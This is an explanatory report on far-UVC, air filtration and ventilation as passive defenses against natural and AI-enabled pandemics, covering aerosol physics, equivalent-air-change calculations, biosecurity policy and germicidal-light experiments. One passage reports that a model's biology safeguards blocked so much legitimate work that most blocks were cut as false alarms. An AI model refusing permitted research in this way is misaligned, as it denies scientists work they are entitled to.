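# Passive Environmental Defenses Against AI-Enabled Biological Threats: Far-UVC, Air Filtration and the Evidence for Them

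## Airborne infection and the ways of cleaning indoor air

Passive environmental defenses are fixtures in buildings that reduce the amount of live pathogen in the air. Once installed, they work continuously, without anyone having to notice an outbreak or identify a microbe first. The main kinds are ventilation, air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapors. Hospitals have relied on some of these for decades. More recent interest comes partly from people who worry about a catastrophic pandemic, including one started by an AI-enabled biological threat. Such a threat is a deliberate or accidental release of a harmful agent that an AI system made easier, more likely or worse. How much these defenses could do against such a pandemic depends first on how respiratory infections spread between people.

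### How infection travels through the air

Viruses and bacteria leave an infected person inside particles of respiratory fluid. Wang, Prather and colleagues (2021), in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, explain that breathing produces these particles by rupturing the film of liquid that lines the small airways, that speech produces more at the vocal folds, and that most of the largest come from saliva. Breathing alone can release up to 7,200 particles per liter of exhaled air. Most are smaller than 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), and smaller particles stay airborne longer. In still air, a 100-micrometer particle falls 1.5 meters in 5 seconds, a 5-micrometer particle in 33 minutes, and a 1-micrometer particle in more than 12 hours.

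The small particles also seem to carry most of the virus. *Heterogeneity of Airborne Virus Transmission in the Built Environment* (Zhang, Krupinsky and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of COVID-19 patients in which particles under 4.5 micrometers held 90% of the viral genetic material. One study had 13 patients and the other had one, so the evidence is limited. People emit anywhere from about one particle per second to more than ten million, and nobody can yet predict who the heavy emitters will be.

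For most of the twentieth century, health agencies taught that respiratory viruses spread mainly on contaminated surfaces and in large droplets, which fall to the ground within a meter or two. The World Health Organization has since changed its vocabulary, and its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) uses "airborne transmission" for the inhalation of infectious particles of any size at any distance. The report has a separate term, "direct deposition", for particles that land directly on someone's eyes, nose or mouth.

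Most airborne infection happens indoors, because outdoor air almost always dilutes the particles faster. *Outdoor transmission of COVID is 18 times less likely than indoor* summarizes a review of COVID-19 studies, which found that fewer than 10% of reported infections occurred outdoors and that the odds of transmission were 18.7 times higher indoors. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 57.9, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but even the low end is a big difference. The best-known single outbreak occurred at a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington, in March 2020, where 53 of the 61 people present became infected.

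### Close range and shared air

Breath leaves the mouth as a jet. Someone standing in front of the speaker inhales it before it spreads out, while everyone else in the room inhales what remains after it mixes with the surrounding air. Cleaning the room's air greatly reduces exposure from the mixed air but has little effect on exposure from the jet.

Henriques, Jia and colleagues (2025) modeled close-range and room-air transmission together in *An integrated airborne transmission risk assessment model for respiratory viruses*, building on work at the physics laboratory CERN. They estimated that 15 minutes of talking face to face without masks can carry the same risk as eight hours in a poorly ventilated office. In their model of a patient ward, the close-range dose was ten times the dose from room air.

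Cleaning the air helps even less in an emergency room. In *Transmission of respiratory infectious diseases based on real close contact behavior*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) used video of a clinical skills competition in Hong Kong to measure, second by second, how close doctors and nurses stood to three patients, two of them mannequins. They then used the distances to model COVID-19 transmission. In the model, raising the ventilation from one air change per hour to six cut the risk from shared air by 32% to 44%, but cut the total risk by only 1.6% to 5.6%, because nearly all the risk came from working half a meter to a meter from the patient's face. Wearing N95 respirators throughout cut the total risk by 94.7%.

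That is close to the worst case. Pupils spend three to six hours a day in the same classroom, mostly without leaning over one another, so shared air should account for much more of the risk there. The value of clean air therefore varies a good deal between settings, even for a single virus.

### Four ways of cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, through windows, leaks or fans. It is usually measured in air changes per hour, which is the volume of outdoor air that enters in an hour divided by the volume of the room. Zhang and colleagues report medians of 0.7 for homes and 1 for offices in a sample from three American cities, compared with 6 to 12 in hospitals. Ventilating every building like a hospital is difficult mostly because of the energy needed to heat or cool the incoming air.

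Filtration pulls air through a fibrous material that traps particles, whatever microbe they contain. The filter can be part of a building's central system or a portable purifier with its own fan. Central systems can often take a MERV-13 filter, which catches at least half of the smallest particles in its rating test. HEPA filters catch at least 99.97% of particles at the size hardest to trap, but central systems rarely use them because they strongly resist airflow, according to the *Ventilation FAQs* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Filters do not replace stale air, and CDC (2023) warns that neither they nor ultraviolet lamps can substitute for the outdoor air that building codes require.

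Germicidal ultraviolet damages the microbes inside airborne particles so that they can no longer infect anyone, though the particles stay in the air. How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the light and how susceptible the microbe is. Conventional lamps emit at 254 nanometers, a wavelength that irritates skin and eyes, so installers keep the light away from people by putting it inside ventilation ducts or confining it to the space above everyone's heads. There it treats air that rises from warm bodies and equipment and later sinks back into the room. These upper-room systems have been widely used against tuberculosis since the 1980s. Far-UVC lamps emit at shorter wavelengths, usually 222 nanometers, which penetrate living tissue much less, so they can shine into the occupied part of the room, including the air between two people talking. The CDC still regards far-UVC as an emerging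 technology and says questions remain about how well it works in real rooms when exposure stays within safe limits.

Disinfecting vapors put a germicide into the air. Products on the market include dry hydrogen peroxide and chemical fogs. A vapor can reach every corner of a room without a fan or a line of sight, but the occupants also breathe it. CDC notes that some research has found such exposures harmful under certain conditions, such as high concentrations, and that these products have less of a track record than the other methods. It advises buyers to ask for independent test data from rooms in use.

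### What makes a defense passive

Most of the familiar tools against an epidemic are active, meaning that people have to do something, usually after learning that there is a problem. Developers can make a vaccine only once they know what it should protect against. A test detects only the pathogen it was designed for. Masks work only while people wear them. Case finding, isolation and contact tracing all begin after someone has recognized a case.

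According to figures collected by Wang and colleagues, 20% to 45% of people infected with COVID-19 never developed symptoms, and infectiousness peaked between two days before symptoms began and one day after. Measures that start only when people feel ill therefore miss much of the spread. Donald Milton, who studies airborne infection at the University of Maryland, says in Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* that ultraviolet light can be running "even before you know that you've got a problem".

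There is also the matter of persuasion. The podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, contrasts hand washing, where hospitals had to convince every doctor every single time, with a lamp that someone installs once. (His guests sell far-UVC lamps, and he is an enthusiast himself.)

Active defenses can be stronger than passive ones. In the emergency room that Cao and colleagues modeled, respirators were far more effective than ventilation. The argument for passive defenses is that they are already on, though this is only partly true of real equipment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a central system that runs only to meet heating or cooling demand filters the air just 20% to 27% of the time in mild weather. Filters also clog, and noise limits how people use portable purifiers. ASHRAE 241, the American engineering standard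 for infectious aerosols, requires its clean-air levels only while a building is in "infection risk management mode", and it leaves open who decides when that mode begins. A building that waits for that decision is relying on an active defense, even if the equipment is already installed.

### Putting clean air on one scale

Engineers compare an open window, a filter and a lamp by converting each into equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). This is the number of times per hour clean air would have to replace the room's air to remove pathogens as fast as the method removes or inactivates them. A purifier's eACH is its clean air delivery rate (CADR), the volume of particle-free air it supplies per hour, divided by the volume of the room.

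The effect on the air follows from a simple balance. An infected person adds pathogen to the room at some steady rate, and the room loses pathogen in proportion to how much is there. The concentration therefore climbs until losses match emissions. At that point it equals the emission rate divided by the product of room volume and removal rate. A purifier raises the removal rate and changes nothing else, so emissions and volume cancel out of the comparison:

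share of pathogen remaining = old removal rate ÷ (old removal rate + added eACH)

In a 75-cubic-meter room, say 5 by 6 meters with a 2.5-meter ceiling, a purifier with a CADR of 300 cubic meters per hour adds 300 ÷ 75 = 4 eACH. If the room already gets 1.5 air changes per hour, the share remaining is 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 27%. The same purifier has less effect in a larger room with more ventilation. In a 300-cubic-meter classroom that already gets 3 air changes per hour, it adds only 1 eACH, which leaves 75%.

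The formula also shows why each further air change buys less. For the 75-cubic-meter room:

| Added eACH | CADR needed (m³ per hour) | Shared-air concentration, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 43% |
| 4 | 300 | 27% |
| 8 | 600 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,200 | 9% |

The first 4 eACH remove 73% of the original pathogen, and the next 4 remove only about another 11%. *Consumer Room Air Cleaners and Equivalent Air Changes per Hour* (2026), from AHAM, the trade association of American appliance makers, shows the same pattern for smoke that leaks in from outdoors, with reductions of 45% at 1 eACH, 77% at 4 and 89% at 10. The pattern is similar when clearing a room after an infected person has left. *Air changes/hour (ACH) and time required for airborne-contaminant removal by efficiency* (2020), a table from California's health department (CDPH), shows that removing 99% of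 the particles takes 138 minutes at 2 air changes per hour, 69 at 4, 28 at 10 and 6 at 50.

Official targets fall near the bend in this curve. CDC recommends 5 or more air changes per hour. CDPH's *Interim Guidance for Ventilation, Filtration, and Air Quality in Indoor Environments* sets a minimum of 5, or 30 cubic feet per minute for each occupant if that is more. The Lancet COVID-19 Commission's *Proposed Non-infectious Air Delivery Rates for Reducing Exposure to Airborne Respiratory Diseases* (2022) rates 4 as good, 6 as better and anything above 6 as best. Because the curve flattens, very high eACH figures for lamps can make the benefit look larger than it is. In the example room, going from 20 to 100 eACH raises the reduction from 93% to 98.5%. Whether that difference matters depends on how contagious the pathogen is.

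### Where the formula breaks down

A room also loses airborne pathogen when particles settle on surfaces and microbes die in the air, but the simple version counts only ventilation as a loss before the purifier is added. *Experimental measurement of respiratory particles dispersed by wind instruments* (2022) uses a natural inactivation rate of about 0.64 per hour for the COVID-19 virus. Adding that rate to both sides of the example raises the 27% to 35%. Leaving out other losses overstates the purifier's benefit, especially for microbes that die quickly in the air.

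The formula also describes a steady state, which takes time to reach. This probably explains why a sixfold increase in ventilation reduced even the shared-air risk in the emergency room so little. The average treatment there lasted between 13 and 23 minutes, too short for the concentration in the air to approach its steady state.

The calculation also assumes that the room's air is evenly mixed, which it often isn't. Zhang and colleagues report hotspots with up to ten times the concentration elsewhere in the same room, and CDC multiplies ideal clearance times by a factor of 1 to 10 to allow for imperfect mixing. Assuming even mixing can make the calculated concentration too low or too high. *The effect of local ventilation on a spatiotemporal model of airborne disease* (2023) compares the even-mixing calculation with one that tracks airflow around a purifier. The even-mixing calculation substantially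 overstates the concentration throughout the room when the infected person sits where air flows into the machine. When the person sits elsewhere, the two mostly agree, more closely for a weak purifier than for a strong one.

The formula does not apply to two people talking face to face. It includes only what the purifier removes after exhaled breath has mixed into the whole room, and by then the listener has already inhaled some of the speaker's breath directly.

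### From cleaner air to a smaller epidemic

A device that cuts the concentration of virus in shared air to 27% of its original level may reduce infections by less than 73%. The standard Wells–Riley equation puts a person's risk at 1 − e^(−dose), where the dose is the amount of infectious material inhaled, so at high doses a small change in dose barely changes the risk. Wang and colleagues give an attack rate of 87% for the Skagit choir, which corresponds to a dose of about 2. Reducing that dose by 73% would lower the attack rate to 43%, preventing about half the infections if all of them came through shared air. If the risk were only 5% to begin with, infections would fall nearly in proportion to the concentration.

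Proponents of clean air as a defense against pandemics therefore have to show three things. First, the device reduces the amount of live pathogen in the air of a real, occupied room. Second, that reduction leads to fewer infections among people who are also exposed at close range, at home and on the bus. Third, it prevents enough infections, across enough buildings, to lower the number of people each case infects and so make the epidemic smaller.

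## The case for defenses that do not depend on the attacker

A filter or a germicidal lamp treats an engineered virus the same way as a natural one. For people who worry about deliberate pandemics, that is most of the attraction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Biotechnology, and now AI, may be increasing the number of people who could cause a pandemic.
2. Restrictions on AI models and laboratory materials will stop some of those people, but probably not all.
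3. Once a contagious pathogen is loose, detection and vaccines take time, and a fast one could infect much of the population first.
4. A barrier to transmission that is already in place is therefore valuable, whoever released the pathogen and for whatever reason.

Even if every step of the argument holds, cleaning the air might be too ineffective or too expensive to serve as the barrier. Only experiments and cost estimates can settle that.

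### Delay, detect, defend

The argument owes much to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to build a virus from its published genome. But nobody had yet identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He feared that well-meaning researchers would soon identify one and publish it.

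"Delay" means keeping that knowledge and the necessary materials out of reach for as long as possible, through a treaty against the riskiest experiments, liability rules and the screening of DNA orders. "Detect" means sequencing the genetic material in wastewater at major airports, without looking for any particular microbe. "Defend" means preventing infections. Esvelt proposed comfortable, reliable respirators for the roughly one-tenth of the population that keeps food, water, power, policing and health care going, along with germicidal light and better ventilation in buildings.

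Esvelt wanted the fixtures as well as the respirators because respirators only help people who choose to wear them. In a pandemic with a very high death rate, people would wear them out of fear. But a pathogen that seemed mild, or took years to do its damage, might spread through most of the population before people put them on. Esvelt's example is HIV, but it spreads through sex and blood, so no lamp or filter would have slowed it. An airborne virus with a long period before symptoms would be a better example.

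Esvelt also thought that employers might pay for the fixtures. He cited an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. If the lamps prevented enough colds and flu to pay for themselves, they would protect against a pandemic at no extra cost. In 2022 this was only a hope because, as Esvelt acknowledged, nobody had yet tested how well the light blocks transmission among people.

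### How much AI adds

Esvelt bases his numbers on cheaper DNA, published genomes and better laboratory instructions. AI might raise those numbers by giving would-be attackers expertise they lack. Early tests found little sign of this. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported that teams planning a hypothetical attack did no better with chatbots than with the internet alone, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Those chatbots were far weaker than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about the risk today.

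More recent evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model met CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

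Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not trigger CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a trial in which participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't have succeeded. Anthropic also found that the model overestimates how new its ideas are and cites papers that are only superficially relevant.

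People who doubt that AI adds much can point to those feasibility scores and to the work needed to turn a plan into a weapon. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes that useful progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Attackers need these too. CB-1 covers chemical weapons, which are not contagious, so a CB-1 rating is only weak evidence about pandemics. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra says that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

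The tests may also be inadequate. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers of the September judgment encouraged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent assessments. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing that threshold, and he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

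Natural pandemics are a reason to build a barrier even if AI adds no risk, but any risk AI does add strengthens the case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a severe natural pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year and a deliberate one 0.2%, and that AI raises the deliberate risk fivefold, to 1%. If both kinds are equally bad, expected harm rises by about a third, and so does the value of a barrier that works equally well against both. If a deliberate pandemic would be ten times as bad, expected harm triples. How much AI strengthens the case therefore depends heavily on how much worse a deliberate pandemic would be, and the system cards contain little guidance on that.

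### Restrictions on models and materials

AI companies limit what their models will do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

Such safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms. It kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Any company that wants biologists as customers will face the same pressure to loosen its safeguards.

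Some people have already tried to misuse the models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were also involved. The safeguards caught these users, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. The scientists fit better with the worry that AI will speed up people who already have skills and equipment than with the popular image of the untrained loner.

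A company's safeguards also cover only its own models. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open-source biological tools and data, which anyone can download, than about the proprietary ones held by drug companies.

Restrictions on materials could be very effective. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening of DNA orders would reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold, a bigger effect than anyone expects from ventilation. But a hundredfold cut in a pool of 30,000 capable people still leaves 300, and screening doesn't stop a virus from jumping from an animal or escaping from an authorized laboratory. These remaining risks justify a barrier even if restrictions work well.

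### The race between a virus and a vaccine

Governments aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. Esvelt compares this timeline with the spread of omicron, the COVID-19 variant that scientists in South Africa sequenced on November 11, 2021. A hundred days later, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. Factories would still have to make the doses, and clinics would have to give them.

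Omicron was unusually contagious, and a slower-spreading virus would leave more time to respond, but a deliberate release could begin in several places at once. Esvelt expects even the best contact tracing systems to fail against a virus that spreads as quickly as influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. A vaccine isn't guaranteed either, since four decades of work on HIV have not produced one.

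In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), Patel, Milton and other researchers at RAND worked out what it would take to survive until medicines arrive. They considered a "fast" pathogen that spreads more quickly than countermeasures can be deployed, a "silent" one that infects much of the population before symptoms appear, and a "saturating" one that multiplies and persists in the environment. For the fast pathogen, they recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for vital workers and enough air-cleaning equipment to give every vital workplace 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). In a room that already gets 1.5 air changes per hour, adding 2.5 would reduce the concentration in shared air to 38% of its original level. That would help, but it would not be enough alone against a lethal virus, and most of the protection in their plan comes from the respirators.

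Patel and colleagues' air cleaners are also only partly passive, because a stockpiled purifier protects nobody until someone notices the outbreak, ships the machine and plugs it in. Since the silent pathogen is so hard to notice, the researchers add a huge sequencing program covering wastewater from ten airports and daily nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Equipment already running in ordinary buildings would start work sooner. Unlike a stockpile, it would also have to provide enough benefit between pandemics to justify its cost.

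### What "attacker-independent" covers

A defense is attacker-independent if its effect does not depend on who released a pathogen, why, or with what tools. A purifier that removes 73% of a virus from shared air will do so whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using the best available AI model. Its effect also does not depend on whether the attacker can be deterred. Esvelt thinks some attackers cannot be, such as members of apocalyptic cults who want mass death for its own sake.

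A defense that does not depend on the attacker can still work better against some pathogens than others, since some microbes are more resistant to ultraviolet light. Attackers can also respond to it. Lamps and filters are visible, and someone planning an attack could look for a way around them. Vaccines are more vulnerable to this problem. Esvelt expects capable attackers to be able to engineer agents that evade publicly known medicines. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded that biology currently favors the attacker, who needs only one gap while defenders must cover them all. Clean air closes a large gap because respiratory viruses are the obvious candidates for a fast pandemic. Forcing an attacker to give them up would help a lot, but it would not end the threat.

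### What clean air leaves open

Diseases also spread through food, water, insects, sex, blood and touch, and cleaner air has little or no effect on most of these routes. Far-UVC light that shines into a room can disinfect exposed surfaces as well as air. This is one reason that Rethink Priorities' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* calls far-UVC potentially the most effective measure of its kind, though too expensive at current prices to install on a large scale.

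These defenses also protect people only where they are installed. Outdoor infection is a minor gap, at least for COVID-19, which rarely spread outdoors. Homes are a much bigger gap, because a lamp at the office does not stop people from infecting those they live with. Since homes have little ventilation, a purifier could make their air much cleaner, but few healthy people will run one all night for years in case of a pandemic.

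Very large releases pose the same problem as the high doses at the Skagit choir practice, but to a greater degree. Under the Wells–Riley equation, someone who inhales a dose of 10 is almost certain to be infected, and a purifier that removes 73% of that dose lowers the risk only to 93%. The purifier can still slow later spread from the people infected at the start, but only if the disease is contagious.

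A highly contagious pathogen poses a similar problem even without a large release. Esvelt, though enthusiastic about far-UVC, expected that installing the lamps available in 2022 everywhere would probably fail to contain a new virus as contagious as measles. He thought containment would require light strong enough to clean the air between two people while they talk.

Finally, the equipment has to keep working. Anyone who can reach a switch can turn it off, and a failed lamp or clogged filter may go unnoticed for months. Neglect is probably more common than deliberate tampering.

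### What layering can fix

Combining a filter with a lamp helps against microbes that resist light, because the filter can still catch them. It also guards against failure or tampering, provided the two devices don't share a power supply or control system. Fifty separate fixtures in a building are harder to disable than a single central unit.

When two air-cleaning methods run in the same room, their removal rates add, so together they help less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. In the 75-cubic-meter example room, a purifier adding 4 eACH leaves 27% of the pathogen in shared air. A lamp adding another 4 eACH lowers that to 16%, the same as a single device adding 8 eACH, rather than to 27% of 27%, or about 7%. If the microbe is completely resistant to light, the figure stays at 27%.

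A respirator filters the air again just before the wearer inhales it. In the room with only the purifier, someone wearing a respirator that lets through a tenth of the particles would inhale 27% × 10%, or about 3%, of the original dose. The respirator also protects against the breath of someone standing close by. The RAND plan therefore pairs air cleaning with respirators, even though respirators, unlike air cleaning, require people to notice the threat and act.

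Adding more air-cleaning equipment does not stop pathogens from spreading through food, blood or insects, because every layer acts only on airborne transmission. Equipment at the office also does not protect people at home. For the saturating pathogen, Patel and colleagues turn to pressurized shelters with filtered air and fully enclosed suits, which only a small part of the population could use for long. These gaps call for other kinds of protection, such as DNA screening and early detection.

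### Clean air in current plans

OpenAI's biodefense plan of June 2026 has five pillars: access to its models for trusted defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and preparedness, and measurement of risks and results. The plan mentions clean-air technologies once, under preparedness, in a list of things AI may help develop and deploy, alongside better respiratory protection, environmental monitoring and infection control. The passage is about reducing transmission "during biological events", which is closer to emergency response than to equipment that is always on. However, the plan is about using OpenAI's models, which can contribute more to vaccine design than to installing lamps in schools.

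In January 2026, RAND and the organization Helena brought 22 people together to propose protections against AI-enabled biological threats. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work as covering technical, policy, operational and organizational measures. Its examples of problems are AI model capabilities, vulnerable infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. Clean air is not among them, though it could fall under several of those headings. Guerra's later RAND report, from August, has nine measures, which Axios describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. These mostly act before a release, while clean air matters afterward. Of these RAND studies, only the one by Patel and colleagues sets a number for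 air cleaning, and it does so only for vital workplaces.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), proposes making biological attacks less attractive by persuading adversaries that the attacks would fail, stay small or bring no advantage. Buildings that slow transmission would fit this idea well, and unlike a threat of punishment, they would still reduce the damage done by someone who can't be deterred. In the report's outline, however, the chapter on readiness and response concerns manufacturing capacity, crisis decisions, medical countermeasures and clinical trials, and the resilience chapter stresses biotechnology, data and supply chains.

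The preference for medicines predates concern about AI. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* traces it to the US government's medical countermeasures program, which has spent most of its budget developing a separate product for each pathogen. Air filtration, far-UVC, disinfecting vapors and better respirators don't fit that model, and the federal program for advanced research and development does not cover them.

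## Chamber and room experiments with germicidal ultraviolet light

Researchers have tested germicidal ultraviolet (GUV) light on airborne microbes in small benchtop chambers, in sealed rooms into which they spray microbes, and in a few rooms in everyday use. These experiments consistently find that the light reduces live pathogen in the air, but their estimates of how fast it does so differ, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

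### How the light inactivates microbes

DNA and RNA strongly absorb the 254-nanometer light of conventional germicidal lamps, which damages them so that the microbe can no longer reproduce. At 222 nanometers, proteins absorb much of the light as well. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence going back to the 1960s that viruses exposed to such wavelengths lose infectivity much faster than absorption by their genetic material would predict. One proposed explanation is that the virus's proteins absorb the energy and pass it to the RNA beside them. Another is that the damaged proteins bond to the RNA or break it.

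Proteins absorb 222-nanometer light so strongly that it travels no more than a few micrometers into living tissue. It can still pass through a virus, which is about 0.1 micrometers across, or a typical bacterium, which is about 1 micrometer across. In a person, the dead outer layer of the skin or the eye's tear film absorbs most of the light.

A far-UVC lamp contains krypton and chlorine. An electric discharge makes them combine into krypton chloride, a molecule that holds together only while it has extra energy. It soon falls apart and releases that energy as light, mostly at 222 nanometers. The lamp also emits a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths, so manufacturers add a filter to block them. The filter can also block much of the useful light. *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018), which reported the first far-UVC tests on an airborne virus, used filters rated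 to pass "more than 20%" of it. Many experimenters also cover the lamp with a thin plastic diffuser to spread the beam over more of the room.

### From light to air changes

The dose a microbe receives is the fluence rate (the ultraviolet power reaching it from all directions) multiplied by time. Each additional unit of dose inactivates the same fraction of the microbes that are still alive:

surviving fraction = e^(−k × fluence rate × time)

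The susceptibility constant k, in square centimeters per millijoule, measures how easily the light inactivates a given microbe. If k is 5.9, a dose of 0.39 millijoules per square centimeter leaves 10% of the microbes alive, and twice that dose leaves 1%.

Ventilation also removes a constant fraction of the remaining pathogen per unit of time, so the effect of the light converts directly into eACH. A microwatt delivers a thousandth of a millijoule per second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds. With the fluence rate in microwatts per square centimeter, this gives

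eACH = 3.6 × k × fluence rate

In a room with a fluence rate of 1 microwatt per square centimeter, a published k of 5.9 for OC43, a coronavirus that causes colds, gives 3.6 × 5.9 × 1, or about 21 eACH. For the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, benchtop results imply a k of about 1.2, which gives about 4 eACH.

One microwatt per square centimeter is a realistic level. The international exposure limit of 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours is an average of 0.8 microwatts per square centimeter, and the American guidelines allow considerably more.

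### Measuring k on the bench

Many of the commonly cited k values come from a benchtop chamber at Columbia University. A nebulizer turns a virus solution into fine droplets, which drift past a window lit with ultraviolet light for about 20 seconds. A sampler then collects the virus, and the researchers test how much of it can still infect cells.

Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, used this chamber to test OC43 and another cold virus, 229E. A dose of 1.2 millijoules per square centimeter inactivated 99.9% of OC43, and 1.7 did the same for 229E. The researchers calculated that light at the international limit would inactivate 90% of OC43 in about 8 minutes and 99.9% in about 25. The light in the chamber was over 100 times stronger than that limit, so the estimate assumes that a dose is equally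 effective whether delivered over a few seconds or many minutes.

In *Inactivation Rates for Airborne Human Coronavirus*, the same group (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2022) extended the OC43 measurements to a wider range of doses. A single exponential curve fitted the data poorly, but a two-part curve fitted much better, with a k of 12.4 for 99.7% of the virus and 1.6 for a resistant remainder. They argue that 12.4 is the right figure for real rooms, where the virus receives only small doses.

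A Japanese group, Kitagawa, Nomura and colleagues, has since tested the COVID-19 virus itself. In *Inactivating Effect of 222-nm Far Ultraviolet-C Irradiation on Aerosolized SARS-CoV-2* (2026), they obtained a k of only 1.06 in their own benchtop chamber. The Columbia researchers had expected the virus to be about as susceptible as OC43.

| Airborne microbe | Source | k (cm² per mJ) | eACH at 1 µW/cm² |
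|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 virus | Kitagawa and colleagues, 2026 | 1.06 | 4 |
| *S. aureus* | Implied by Buonanno and colleagues, 2024 | 1.2 | 4 |
| H1N1 influenza | Welch and colleagues, 2018 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Mouse norovirus | Buonanno and colleagues, 2024 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Coronavirus 229E | Buonanno and colleagues, 2020 | 4.1 | 15 |
| Coronavirus OC43 | Buonanno and colleagues, 2020 | 5.9 | 21 |
| Coronavirus OC43 | Welch and colleagues, 2022 | 12.4 | 45 |
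| H1N1 influenza | Buonanno and colleagues, 2024 | 20.1 | 72 |

The two influenza figures are hard to reconcile because they differ elevenfold despite coming from the same laboratory and the same strain. The switch to a two-part curve cannot fully explain the difference. At a dose of 0.8 millijoules, which the 2018 experiment included, the older fit gives about 24% survival and the newer one about 1%. The group also changed how it collected the virus and tested infectivity between the two experiments.

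At the international limit, a k of 1.06 gives 3 eACH, while a k of 12.4 gives 36. In a room that already gets 1.5 air changes per hour, adding 3 eACH leaves 33% of the virus in the shared air, and adding 36 leaves 4%.

Independent measurements like Kitagawa's are especially useful because Columbia has a financial interest in the technology. Columbia has licensed some of it to Ushio, which made the lamps used in the university's later bench tests. David Brenner, who co-authored all the Columbia studies discussed here and the room-sized experiments described next, shares a related patent.

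### A sealed room in Leeds

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a sealed 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds, about the size of a single hospital room. The researchers sprayed *S. aureus* into the chamber continuously while ventilating it at 3 air changes per hour. Once the concentration was steady, they switched on one or five ceiling lamps and measured how far the concentration fell.

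Five lamps at full power reduced the live bacteria by 98.4%. The researchers calculated eACH by multiplying the ventilation rate by the ratio of the old concentration to the new one, minus one, which gives 3 × (1 ÷ 0.016 − 1), or about 184. This method becomes very sensitive when few bacteria are left, and one standard deviation spans 128 to 322 eACH. With five lamps at a lower setting, close to the international exposure limit, the reduction was 92%, or about 35 eACH. At a tenth of that output, it was only 29%, or a little over 1 eACH.

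Eadie and colleagues point out that a portable purifier would provide about 6 to 16 eACH in the same chamber, so the lamps did considerably better at the two higher settings. The group later estimated the room's average fluence rate at about 2.5 microwatts at full power and 0.35 at the middle setting. With the benchtop k of 1.2, the formula predicts only 11 and 1.5 eACH, which would put the middle setting well below the purifier. The measured values were about 17 to 23 times higher than predicted.

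Hiwar, Adamson and colleagues (2025) varied the ventilation and added a second bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in a follow-up study, *Experimental analysis to quantify inactivation of microorganisms by Far-UVC irradiation*. One lamp reduced both species by about 95% at 3 air changes per hour. The reduction was roughly similar when they moved the air inlets and outlets.

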